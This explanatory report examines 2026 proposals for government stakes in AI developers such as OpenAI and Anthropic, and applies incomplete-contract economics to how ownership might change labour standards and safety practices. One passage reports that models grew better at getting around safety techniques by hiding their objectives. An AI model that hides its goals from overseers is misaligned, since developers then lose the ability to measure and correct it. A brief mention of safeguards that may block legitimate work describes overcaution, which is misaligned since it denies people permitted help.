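# Effects of public ownership of AI developers on labour standards and safety practices

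## What is public ownership of an AI developer, and who proposes it?

Public ownership of an AI developer means that a government, or a fund belonging to a government, owns all or part of an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models. The best-known developers in the United States, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are private companies. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator from Vermont, President Donald Trump, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, all proposed that the American public should own part of them. Most of the debate since then has been about money and who controls the technology. But public ownership could also change labour standards (the rules and practice on pay, hours, job security, union rights, workplace injury and protection for people who report wrongdoing) and safety practices (what a developer does to keep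 its systems from harming others).

Public ownership can be confused with "going public", which means listing a company's shares on a stock exchange, where private investors can buy them. A government gets no shares from a listing unless it buys some. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning listings in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

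### From a few shares to a state laboratory

The forms of public ownership differ mainly in how much the state gets to decide. At the weak end, the state holds a passive minority stake. It owns some shares, hopes they gain value, and leaves others to run the company. The US government took roughly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by investing $8.9 billion in common stock, according to *Public ownership of AI?* (Hajdari). It has since taken such stakes regularly. When the Department of Commerce offered money to a group of quantum-computing companies in May 2026, it required a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each, according to its standards agency (NIST, 2026). *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that five awards, together worth up to $775 million, became final on 8 September.

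A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto a specified list of decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The US government acquired one in US Steel in 2025. The state earns little or nothing from a golden share and has no say over decisions outside the list.

Sanders wants a much larger stake of 50 per cent, with voting rights. A shareholder with half the votes can block any resolution that needs a majority, but needs support from another shareholder to pass one.

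Beyond that point the state owns the whole organisation, which can take several forms. A wholly owned corporation keeps its own board and accounts and continues to sell its services. Électricité de France is the classic example. Hajdari writes that roughly 200 generating companies, 100 transport firms and 1,150 distributors shared the business before the French state nationalised electricity in the 1940s. A government agency has no shares. The legislature votes its budget, and its staff are public employees. The United States' national laboratories are a hybrid. At Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, while a contractor runs the laboratory and employs its staff.

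*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator), discusses both turning the two companies into "government agencies" and managing their research like "national labs". The same researcher could have a different employer under each arrangement, and so different rights at work.

Finally, a state can build its own laboratory without taking over private ones. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. People often call this approach public AI, meaning models that public bodies build or run as a service.

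### Control without ownership, and the reverse

A government can own shares in a company without being able to give it orders, as with a non-controlling stake in a quantum company. In June 2026, the US government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it influenced when both companies made powerful models available, which is an important part of safety practices. Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5, because of a government order to keep the technology away from foreign nationals. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration. The government lifted its curbs on Anthropic's models on 30 June, according to BNN Bloomberg.

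In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash counts subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as early steps of nationalisation, and says that by this definition the nationalisation of AI "has already begun". The list is useful, but the definition makes it hard to ask what state ownership would add, because it already counts measures such as export controls as nationalisation. In the ordinary sense, nationalisation is the transfer of a company from private to state ownership. That has not happened to any leading AI developer, so most of the evidence on the effects of nationalisation has to come from other industries.

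### Whose work, and whose safety

Of the three groups of people who do the work behind an AI model, the most visible are laboratory staff, the researchers and engineers. Many of them hold shares in their employer, so a change of owner directly affects their pay. Schneier and Sanders propose aligning that pay with the civil service and letting anyone who objects leave. Some of these employees also know things about the risks that outsiders cannot see. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) recounts the case of Jacob Coxon, who announced in September 2026 that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The protection such employees have, before and after resigning, is a matter of both labour standards and safety practices.

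Data workers are the second group. They label the material that models learn from, rate the models' answers and review harmful content, often for a contractor rather than the developer. The third group is the electricians, builders, technicians and guards who build and operate data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run models. Many of them also work for a firm other than the developer. This limits what ownership can do. A federal share in OpenAI would give the government rights over OpenAI, but not over a contractor that hires data workers, except through the terms that OpenAI sets for its suppliers.

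The political debate of 2026 has mostly been about workers whose jobs AI might replace. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026), Lichtenberg put technology layoffs at more than 142,000 for the year by early June, with several companies giving AI investment as the reason. Sanders warned about threatened jobs when he launched his bill, but the press release does not mention the pay or conditions of the people whom AI developers employ. A policy could help displaced workers a great deal without changing data workers' contracts.

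Safety practices begin inside the laboratory, where staff secure models against theft and test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems. Managers may delay or withhold a release, and when something goes wrong the developer can report it or keep quiet. Governments have lately focused on supervising this work. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, though Lichtenberg stresses that it did not require them to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

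People still disagree about how much risk should stop a model's release, and a public owner would face the same question. By October Anthropic was promoting a draft bill under which, in Ackerman's hostile summary, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion in damage.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Altman first suggested a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. OpenAI included a version of the idea in its April 2026 plan, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The plan proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth from AI.

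Sanders announced a far more demanding scheme on 2 June. Three days later Trump told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI companies, which he said "would be a beautiful thing". Both want the public to get a share, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts the voluntary stakes Trump has in mind with Sanders's compulsory tax. Hajdari reports that Altman visited Sanders and told him that he supported the principle but not the 50 per cent figure.

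The proposals met immediate opposition, much of it from the right. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, wrote on the morning of 5 June that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argued that every revolution in communications technology eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth, and he treated these proposals as the latest example.

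Sanders introduced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, like those of Norway and Alaska. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own stock, and a seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them. Sanders's office promised a first annual payment of more than $1,000 a person in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is consistent with dividing 5 per cent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, among some 340 million people. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* noted that Sanders conceded many AI firms make no profit. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal documents that Lichtenberg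 cites. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress.

On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company and had proposed that other American developers do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. At The Decoder's valuation of $850 billion, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join. A few days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

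The summer's commentary did not divide neatly by party. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Masnick called nationalising industries a "genuinely terrible socialist idea" and mocked Republicans for taking it up. On the left, Wilkins and Tucker defended government stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), arguing that critics overlook the "civic dividends".

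Calls for complete nationalisation followed, for different reasons. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make money, the government should take over the companies as they fail and run them for the public. At the end of October, Ackerman called for nationalisation on the grounds that AI is dangerous, likening it to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The difference matters for safety practices because a government that takes over a bankrupt laboratory has to find money to keep it going, while one that takes over a laboratory because it is dangerous may want to slow it down.

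### Has the government taken a stake?

As of early December 2026, the US government had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI developer, and the reported 5 per cent offer had produced no public result. But Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June. *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that at the end of July the Department of Commerce was planning to demand equity from seven technology companies in return for federal money.

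The closest thing to a public stake in an AI developer is the one in SandboxAQ, a start-up backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of Commerce awarded the company $500 million to search for new materials for chip factories, and took a minority, non-voting stake and a claim on future royalties. But SandboxAQ's models learn from physics, chemistry and biology rather than human language, according to *SandboxAQ Signs Definitive Agreement with the U.S. Department of Commerce* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), so it does not build general-purpose systems.

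IBM is a borderline case. It trains its own language models, and Lichtenberg and The Decoder both count it among the federal holdings. But Lichtenberg lists it as a quantum-computing company, and it was not among the five companies whose awards became final in September.

Britain launched a £500 million fund in April to invest in British AI companies, Hajdari writes. Kalash mentions reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer.

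People disagree about how these stakes would affect labour and safety standards. Some expect public ownership to raise them, because a commission with votes could, in the words of Sanders's office, "block decisions that hurt the American people". Others expect it to lower them, because a government with money in a company has a financial reason to want the company to grow, as Axios observed, and may become less willing to investigate it, as Kalash fears. A third view is that law and governance matter more than who the owner is. Kalash would therefore leave safety and liability to general laws, independent regulators and courts, and have the state hold any shares passively.

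## Why might the owner's identity change how safe a developer is?

Kalash's view that law matters more than the owner has an exact counterpart in economics. If a government could write down everything it wanted from a company, and courts could enforce every line, ownership would make no difference. Shleifer's *State versus Private Ownership* gives the example of postal services. A government can require a private carrier by contract to deliver to the same places it would tell its own postal service to serve. These can include remote places where a private firm would otherwise lose money, which people cite as a reason for keeping postal services state-owned.

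Ownership matters because no contract or law covers every situation, and the owner decides what to do when something unforeseen happens. Economists call this power residual control rights, an idea Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman in the 1980s. As Hart explained in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003), a government gains these rights when it buys a company that it could otherwise only regulate.

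Suppose that a week before release, a developer's tests give an ambiguous sign that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has run the tests the law requires, but no rule covers ambiguous results. Whoever holds the residual control rights decides whether to release the model.

### A model of hidden quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to run it. Their main case was prisons. In their model, a single manager runs the prison and can put effort into two things.

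A manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when a prison hires cheaper guards and violence rises. The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after the improvement's own costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so society's total gain, or surplus, is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

The government and the manager can both see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so no contract can reward the improvements or forbid the harmful savings. Quality of this kind is called non-contractible.

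c′ is the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ are defined in the same way. Society does best when the last unit of each kind of effort yields a benefit equal to its cost of 1, so c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

A manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone. The manager keeps the whole saving while the government suffers the damage, so the manager cuts too far, until c′ = 1. Improvements are harder to profit from, because the government has to agree to pay for them. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the manager stops improving the prison too soon, at β′/2 = 1.

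If the government owns the prison, the manager is an employee and needs permission for any change. The government considers the damage before it approves a saving, so the two sides bargain over the saving minus the damage, c − b. The manager's position is weak because the government can dismiss the manager and give the idea to a successor. Only a share of the idea's value, λ (between 0 and 1), would be lost if the manager left. The two sides bargain over that share, and the manager gets half of it.

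| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public employee does too little of both, and improves quality less than the private owner unless λ is 1.

### A worked example

Suppose cost-cutting effort e saves c = 4√e but lowers quality by b = ke, where k is the hidden damage per unit of effort. Effort i on improving quality yields a benefit of β = 4√i. A private owner keeps all the cost savings and half the benefit from quality improvements, so the owner chooses e and i where c′ = 2/√e = 1 and β′/2 = 1/√i = 1, which gives e = 4 and i = 1. A public employee keeps only a quarter of any net gain (λ/2, with λ = 0.5), so with k = 1 the employee chooses e = 0.16 and i = 0.25.

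| Hidden damage | Arrangement | e | i | Cost saved | Change in quality | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Best for society | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| k = 1 | Private owner | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| k = 1 | Public employee | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.84 | 3.03 |
| k = 0.25 | Best for society | 2.56 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.36 | 7.2 |
| k = 0.25 | Private owner | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| k = 0.25 | Public employee | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 3.36 |

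When the hidden damage (k) is small, private ownership produces nearly twice the surplus of public ownership. The private owner cuts costs just as hard when the damage is large, because the owner doesn't take k into account. Public ownership produces more surplus once k exceeds about 0.99. If nobody could replace the manager (λ = 1), that threshold would be about 0.41.

So public ownership is better only where cost-cutting does a lot of hidden damage. The example understates how much may be at stake with AI. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a saving never exceeds its value, which here rules out any k above 1, though they say the excluded case is easy to analyse. At k = 2, private ownership yields a surplus of −1, which is worse for society than if the manager had made no effort, while public ownership still yields 2.75.

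Safety corresponds to the quality column. With these numbers, the public operator delivers better quality once k passes about 0.53. Between 0.53 and 0.99 the public operator is safer, but the private one saves enough money to produce more total surplus. Hart and colleagues prove more generally that private operators always have lower costs but may have better or worse quality.

The total is also a poor guide to labour standards, because lower wages count as a saving in the model. Hart and colleagues estimate that private prisons cost perhaps 10 per cent less than public ones, and they attribute the difference to labour. Public guards earned roughly 15 per cent more, and labour made up two-thirds of the cost.

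### What a rule can capture

Some safety practices are easy to write into law. A law can require a developer to give government testers a model 30 days before release, or to report a break-in by a deadline, and a court can check whether it complied. It is much harder to specify how imaginatively the testers should search for dangerous abilities, or how long managers should hold a model back when a result looks odd. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who writes as a former technical employee of a leading laboratory, makes a similar point about models, arguing that the government cannot cleanly specify what training should produce.

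Prison contracts have the same gap. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards, but most required a written policy without specifying its contents. ESMOR, a contractor, ran a detention centre for immigrants in New Jersey under a contract that specified the types of workers it should hire, but it still hired guards whose previous job was guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

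AI developers have at least as much room to choose their safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models that laboratories use internally. Developers also choose how strict to make the safeguards on released models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, while OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might stop legitimate work. An outsider cannot tell from the percentage whether Anthropic aimed its safeguards better or weakened them.

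A developer can also rewrite its own promises, because it holds the residual control rights over them. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026, replacing a commitment that could have stopped a release with goals that it would publish and grade itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

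Turning such promises into contracts would help only partly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a safety contract is weakest when it matters most, because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. A government-owned laboratory cannot withdraw from its owner, though its staff can resign.

### Speed as a form of cost-cutting

Releasing a model early is the AI counterpart of hiring cheap guards. Cutting two weeks from testing saves little in wages, but it brings in revenue sooner, frees computers for the next model and gives rivals less time to win customers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and notes that laboratories must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*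 (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Bills of that size make every week of delay expensive. The developer gets most of the benefit of an early release, while other people bear much of the added risk.

The best theoretical argument for public ownership of AI developers is that an employee on a government salary gains much less from an early release. This argument relies on the weak incentives that people usually criticise in state enterprises, and those incentives also mean the employee gains less from inventing a better safety technique.

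Shleifer thinks the circumstances that favour state ownership are rare. He lists four: cost-cutting does serious hidden damage, innovation is relatively unimportant, customers cannot protect themselves by switching supplier, and suppliers care too little about their reputation. AI plainly meets the condition about hidden damage but seems to fail the one about innovation. Shleifer calls the case for government provision "extremely far-fetched" in industries where innovation is crucial, but he was thinking of innovations that benefit the public. Someone who believes, like Ackerman, that more powerful models are themselves the danger would count slower innovation as a benefit of nationalisation. The theory cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about the size of b.

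Estimates of b differ widely. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If faster releases add to the risk, anyone who accepts even a small fraction of that figure has to put k far above 1, while someone who considers the danger imaginary would put k close to zero and prefer private ownership.

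### Where the model fits AI badly

In the model, the government buys the service, but AI developers sell to customers all over the world. Hart partly addresses this problem when he discusses electricity companies, which also sell to the public. The government's "contract" with such a company is the regulation it imposes, and regulation has gaps just as contracts do.

The harder problem is that developers may not be paid for making AI safer. A private prison earns half the value of a better service because the government will pay for it, but nobody pays OpenAI to protect strangers from its customers. A developer that captures only a share s of an improvement's value stops investing in it when sβ′ = 1, and it tries harder than a public employee only while s is greater than λ/2, which is a quarter in the worked example. Developers may well exceed that threshold for safety features that customers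 want, such as a model that does not delete their files, but they are less likely to do so for protection against an epidemic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that much of its benefit goes to others, which also leads private developers to do too little of it.

Competition could solve the problem if low quality harmed the customers themselves. Hart and colleagues show that when customers can judge quality and suppliers compete perfectly, private supply is the best possible arrangement, because every drop in quality lowers the price. But a customer who uses a model to write malicious software harms other people, and would prefer weaker safeguards.

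Liability law might make the developer pay for the damage instead. A private owner who had to pay for all of b would stop at c′ − b′ = 1, the social optimum. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, though it warns that courts would struggle to establish who caused some of it. However, Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. So liability may work for ordinary accidents but fail for the disasters that worry people most.

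Hart and colleagues also assume that the government can see the damage even if it cannot prove it in court, which may not be true for AI. Nolan writes that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result". If the laboratory cannot measure the damage, a public owner must guess how large it would be before approving a faster release, and loses much of its advantage over a private owner.

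Not all private owners seek only profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Shleifer regards non-profit organisations as a way to get soft incentives without state ownership, and Anthropic's structure shares some features with them. But this protection may weaken over time. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies to OpenAI the idea of "amoral drift", Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way market pressure gradually destroys a company's social mission. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the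 industry does too.

The value of λ is also uncertain. According to jhallard, a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading laboratory and a mediocre one, and they move easily between employers. In the model, scarce staff strengthen the case for public ownership, because the government has to reward them for their ideas. But it can do that only if it can pay them what they are worth, which would be hard under the civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose. In the government takeover that jhallard imagines, the best people leave and the government is left with a company that has fallen behind.

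Hart and colleagues' examples support private ownership in one case and public ownership in another. They would leave the design of weapons to private firms, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very important. But they would keep nuclear weapons under government control. A government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason, whereas it would have to wait for a private company to break its contract, and by then it might be too late. An AI laboratory both designs the system and controls the finished product, so it resembles both the weapons designer and the keeper of the stockpile.

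### Governments with aims of their own

When Hart and colleagues also drop the assumption that the government wants only what is good for society, they find that the result depends on how politicians misbehave. A corrupt politician will sell too much, because a buyer who gets a prison cheaply can expect future profits and will pay a bribe for them. A would-be public manager has no reason to offer a bribe, since the government can still replace them before signing a contract. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs will keep too much in state hands. Hart and colleagues note that overstaffing can even make quality too high, and suggest Air France and Lufthansa, then state airlines, as possible examples.

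Hart and colleagues' corruption argument concerns governments that sell, not a company that offers a government shares in the hope of gentler treatment, which is closer to what critics feared in 2026. Weak government also counts against private ownership. Hart and colleagues write that the US immigration service did not do all it could to enforce ESMOR's contract, and the same sort of officials would have to enforce safety rules on private AI developers.

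Shleifer is more pessimistic about state ownership than the joint paper. He argues that state companies are often inefficient because politicians want them to be. For three decades after the Second World War, British governments spent a fortune keeping coal mines open, which he attributes to the miners' union's power to bring down a government. This protected miners' jobs, but it also shows how an owner that answers to voters can put one group's interests ahead of the enterprise's purpose.

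A government that owned an AI developer might want it to provide military advantage, dividends, jobs, a lead over China and safe models, and these aims often conflict. Donald Trump has written that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and, as Mills reports, has refused to slow the technology down. A president with that view might press a government-owned laboratory to release models faster.

The model can be adjusted for a government that ignores the damage completely. The public employee's condition then becomes (λ/2)c′ = 1, which gives e = 0.25 in the worked example, still far below the private owner's 4. Employees who gain little from cutting corners cut few of them, even under an indifferent government. But this result covers only what employees do on their own initiative. A president can order a release by a certain date, and Hart and colleagues do not model such orders.

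Elections also discourage politicians from delaying a model for safety reasons. A politician who delays a model takes the blame immediately for lost revenue and for falling behind competitors, while nobody sees the accident that the delay prevented. If the accident would have happened after the next election, the politician has even less reason to prevent it. Private managers also have short time horizons, particularly when they are preparing to sell shares, so this problem weakens the case for public ownership but is not an argument for private ownership.

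### Rescue from losses

Another weakness of state enterprises is what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. An organisation has one when it can expect someone, usually the state, to cover its losses. The idea came from the study of socialist economies, but Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, treat it as a feature of market economies too, and compare it with other cases in which people cannot commit themselves in advance.

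Suppose a state laboratory has spent $10 billion training a model that will be worth only $5 billion, and it needs another $3 billion to finish. The government can't recover the first $10 billion, so it gains $2 billion by paying the rest, even though the whole project costs $13 billion and produces only $5 billion. Managers who know the government will pay have little reason to avoid such projects, but a government that could commit to refusing the extra money would discourage managers from starting them.

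Officials may also have personal reasons to keep paying for a failing state company. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that those who supervise such a company prefer to keep it going and gamble on a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting the loss and their own failure.

Public ownership could make a developer safer or less safe. A laboratory that cannot go bankrupt can afford to hold back a model for six months, and its staff need not fear losing their jobs over the delay. But fines and damages are a weaker deterrent when the treasury pays them. Supervisors who are taking risks in the hope that a failing laboratory will recover may also be reluctant to hear that the model meant to save it is unsafe.

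Private companies can have soft budget constraints too. *Private Profits and Public Business*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, observes that a government may struggle to change contractor once it has begun an innovative defence project, so the contractor can demand more money when costs rise. In jhallard's scenario, a private AI developer gets into trouble and the government guarantees its loans and computing bills, because its failure would hurt too many other companies. The government then demands seats on the board. Anthropic seemed far from needing such help in October 2026, when Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion in hand and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

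Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise the leading laboratories if the markets reject them could itself weaken the laboratories' financial discipline. Shareholders would still have reason to be careful if they expected to lose everything in a takeover, but lenders and suppliers would have less reason if they expected the government to honour the laboratories' debts.

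## What could a government shareholder make an AI company do?

In Hart's theory, the owner decides whatever contracts and laws leave open. A company with many shareholders has no single owner who can do that. Its managers make most decisions, a board of directors hires and supervises them, and shareholders elect the board and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. A government that held shares in an AI developer would have to work through the board to change how the company tests its models or treats its staff. The most detailed plan for doing so is the bill Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026.

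### How the government would get half of a company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would therefore apply to chipmakers as well as AI developers.

The company would pay in new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The Treasury would then own half of the 200 shares. The company would receive no money for the new shares, so each old share would lose half its value if the company's total value stayed the same. An engineer whose shares were worth $2 million would be left with $1 million. If the company later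 gave ten new shares to its staff, it would have to create ten more for the fund.

The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including the special shares that give some founders extra votes. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes before the tax would have 30 per cent afterwards. The same rule could weaken the independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. If the right to elect those directors belongs to a class of shares, the fund would hold as many of those shares as the trust and could deadlock the vote.

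A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to raise the fund's stake to 60 per cent, giving it outright control. Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and no firm with another line of business could hold the AI company. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. It would also deprive some AI developers of a rich parent company that could support them through a long delay.

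### Who would cast the votes

Seven commissioners would run the fund from within the Treasury. The Senate majority leader would submit four lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House three, and the president would appoint the commissioners from these lists with the Senate's consent. The minority party would have no list, but no more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

One seat is for a representative of labour and another for a representative of public safety or national security. The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists a seat for "AI safety expertise", but the bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI. Someone who spent a career bringing AI products to market could fill that seat two years after leaving the industry.

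The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill neither ranks these goals nor defines worker welfare, which could mean the welfare of a developer's own staff, its contractors' data workers or everyone whose job AI might replace. The goals can conflict. A long delay might protect the public but force a developer short of cash to lay people off. *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that a commission cannot find one coherent public interest in AI because people want such different things from it.

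The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they fail to. The fund's directors would instead have to advance the five goals, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Nobody could challenge a board's action on the ground that it advanced those goals. The American Action Forum reads this as also protecting private directors who vote with the government. The labour representative would sit on the commission rather than on company boards, so a developer's own workers would not elect anyone.

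### A vote to delay a release

In the earlier example, a developer gets an ambiguous warning about biological weapons a week before release. Suppose its board has ten members, five from the fund and five from the private shareholders, and the chief executive wants to release the model on time.

Shareholders do not normally vote on release dates, so the fund's directors would have to raise the matter. They could ask to see the test results. *Sharing the Algorithm*, the 2025 law article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz that inspired the bill, lists direct access to information and the chance to act before any harm occurs as advantages that owners have over regulators. But if one of the fund's directors proposed six more weeks of testing and the board split five to five, the motion would fail and the chief executive could release the model.

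Now suppose that the company's rules require the board to approve every release. The chief executive needs six votes and gets five, so the model is not released. The directors hold the same views as before, but a tie leaves the default in place, and here the default is no release. The bill has no rule on tied votes or model releases, so the fund's power to stop a release would depend on each company's existing rules.

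Changing those rules would also take six votes, but the fund's directors could bargain for support. Managers usually need the board's approval for large budgets, mergers and senior appointments. The fund's directors could withhold their votes on these until a private director agreed to require board approval for releases. Private directors could bargain in the same way for a faster schedule.

The fund's directors might also persuade a private director that the tests are worrying. The bill's legal protection would help, because that director would not have to fear a lawsuit over lost revenue. The American Action Forum warns that private directors might instead change their votes because they fear government retaliation.

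This assumes that the private shareholders act together, but many small shareholders never vote. If the fund voted all its shares and only 80 per cent of the private shares were voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56 per cent. The candidates with the most votes usually win a contested election, so the fund could fill every seat on the board and then easily approve the delay. A half stake could therefore give the fund full control of a company with millions of small investors, but lead to deadlock at a company with a few large, allied ones.

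A delay at one developer would not slow its rivals. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies or has that effect. Imposing the same six-week delay on OpenAI and Anthropic might break this rule. The commission could perhaps pause one company, but it would struggle to arrange the joint pause that would relieve the pressure to race.

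The public might not find out what had happened. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but its annual report on boardroom decisions could leave out confidential company information, such as a worrying test result.

### What a slowdown would cost each voter

Senator Bernie Sanders said of AI in a press release from his office that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". But his proposed fund would also give the public a financial reason to keep AI companies growing. The planned 5 per cent payout comes to about $1,030 a person a year, so a 10 per cent fall in the fund's value would cut each person's annual payout by about $103.

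The cost of a safety decision would depend on how many companies it affected and for how long. The bill bases the payout on the fund's average month-end value, so a brief drop would have little effect. The table assumes that the government pays out the full 5 per cent in equal shares.

| What happens | Fall in the fund's value | Cost to each person that year |
|---|---|---|
| One $1 trillion company loses 10% for a month | $50 billion | $0.61 |
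| One $1 trillion company loses 10% for a year | $50 billion | $7 |
| Every company loses 10% for a year | $700 billion | $103 |

Few voters would object to a delay that cost them $7. The fund would lose even less if customers moved to a rival it also half owned. The incentive to avoid such losses matters much more for measures that slow the whole industry.

Even $103 is little to pay for protection against a serious danger. If people value preventing a death at $10 million, roughly what US regulators assume, a person should accept that loss in return for any slowdown that cut their risk of dying that year by more than about 1 in 100,000. But someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would notice only the smaller payment.

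Alaska's oil fund gives some idea of how much variation in payments people will tolerate. It paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. The fund survived that drop, which was about nineteen times as large as $103. But Alaskans could not blame the drop on a commissioner who had deliberately slowed the oil industry. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported the half stake. Support for receiving shares does not show how people would react if a safety decision reduced the shares' value.

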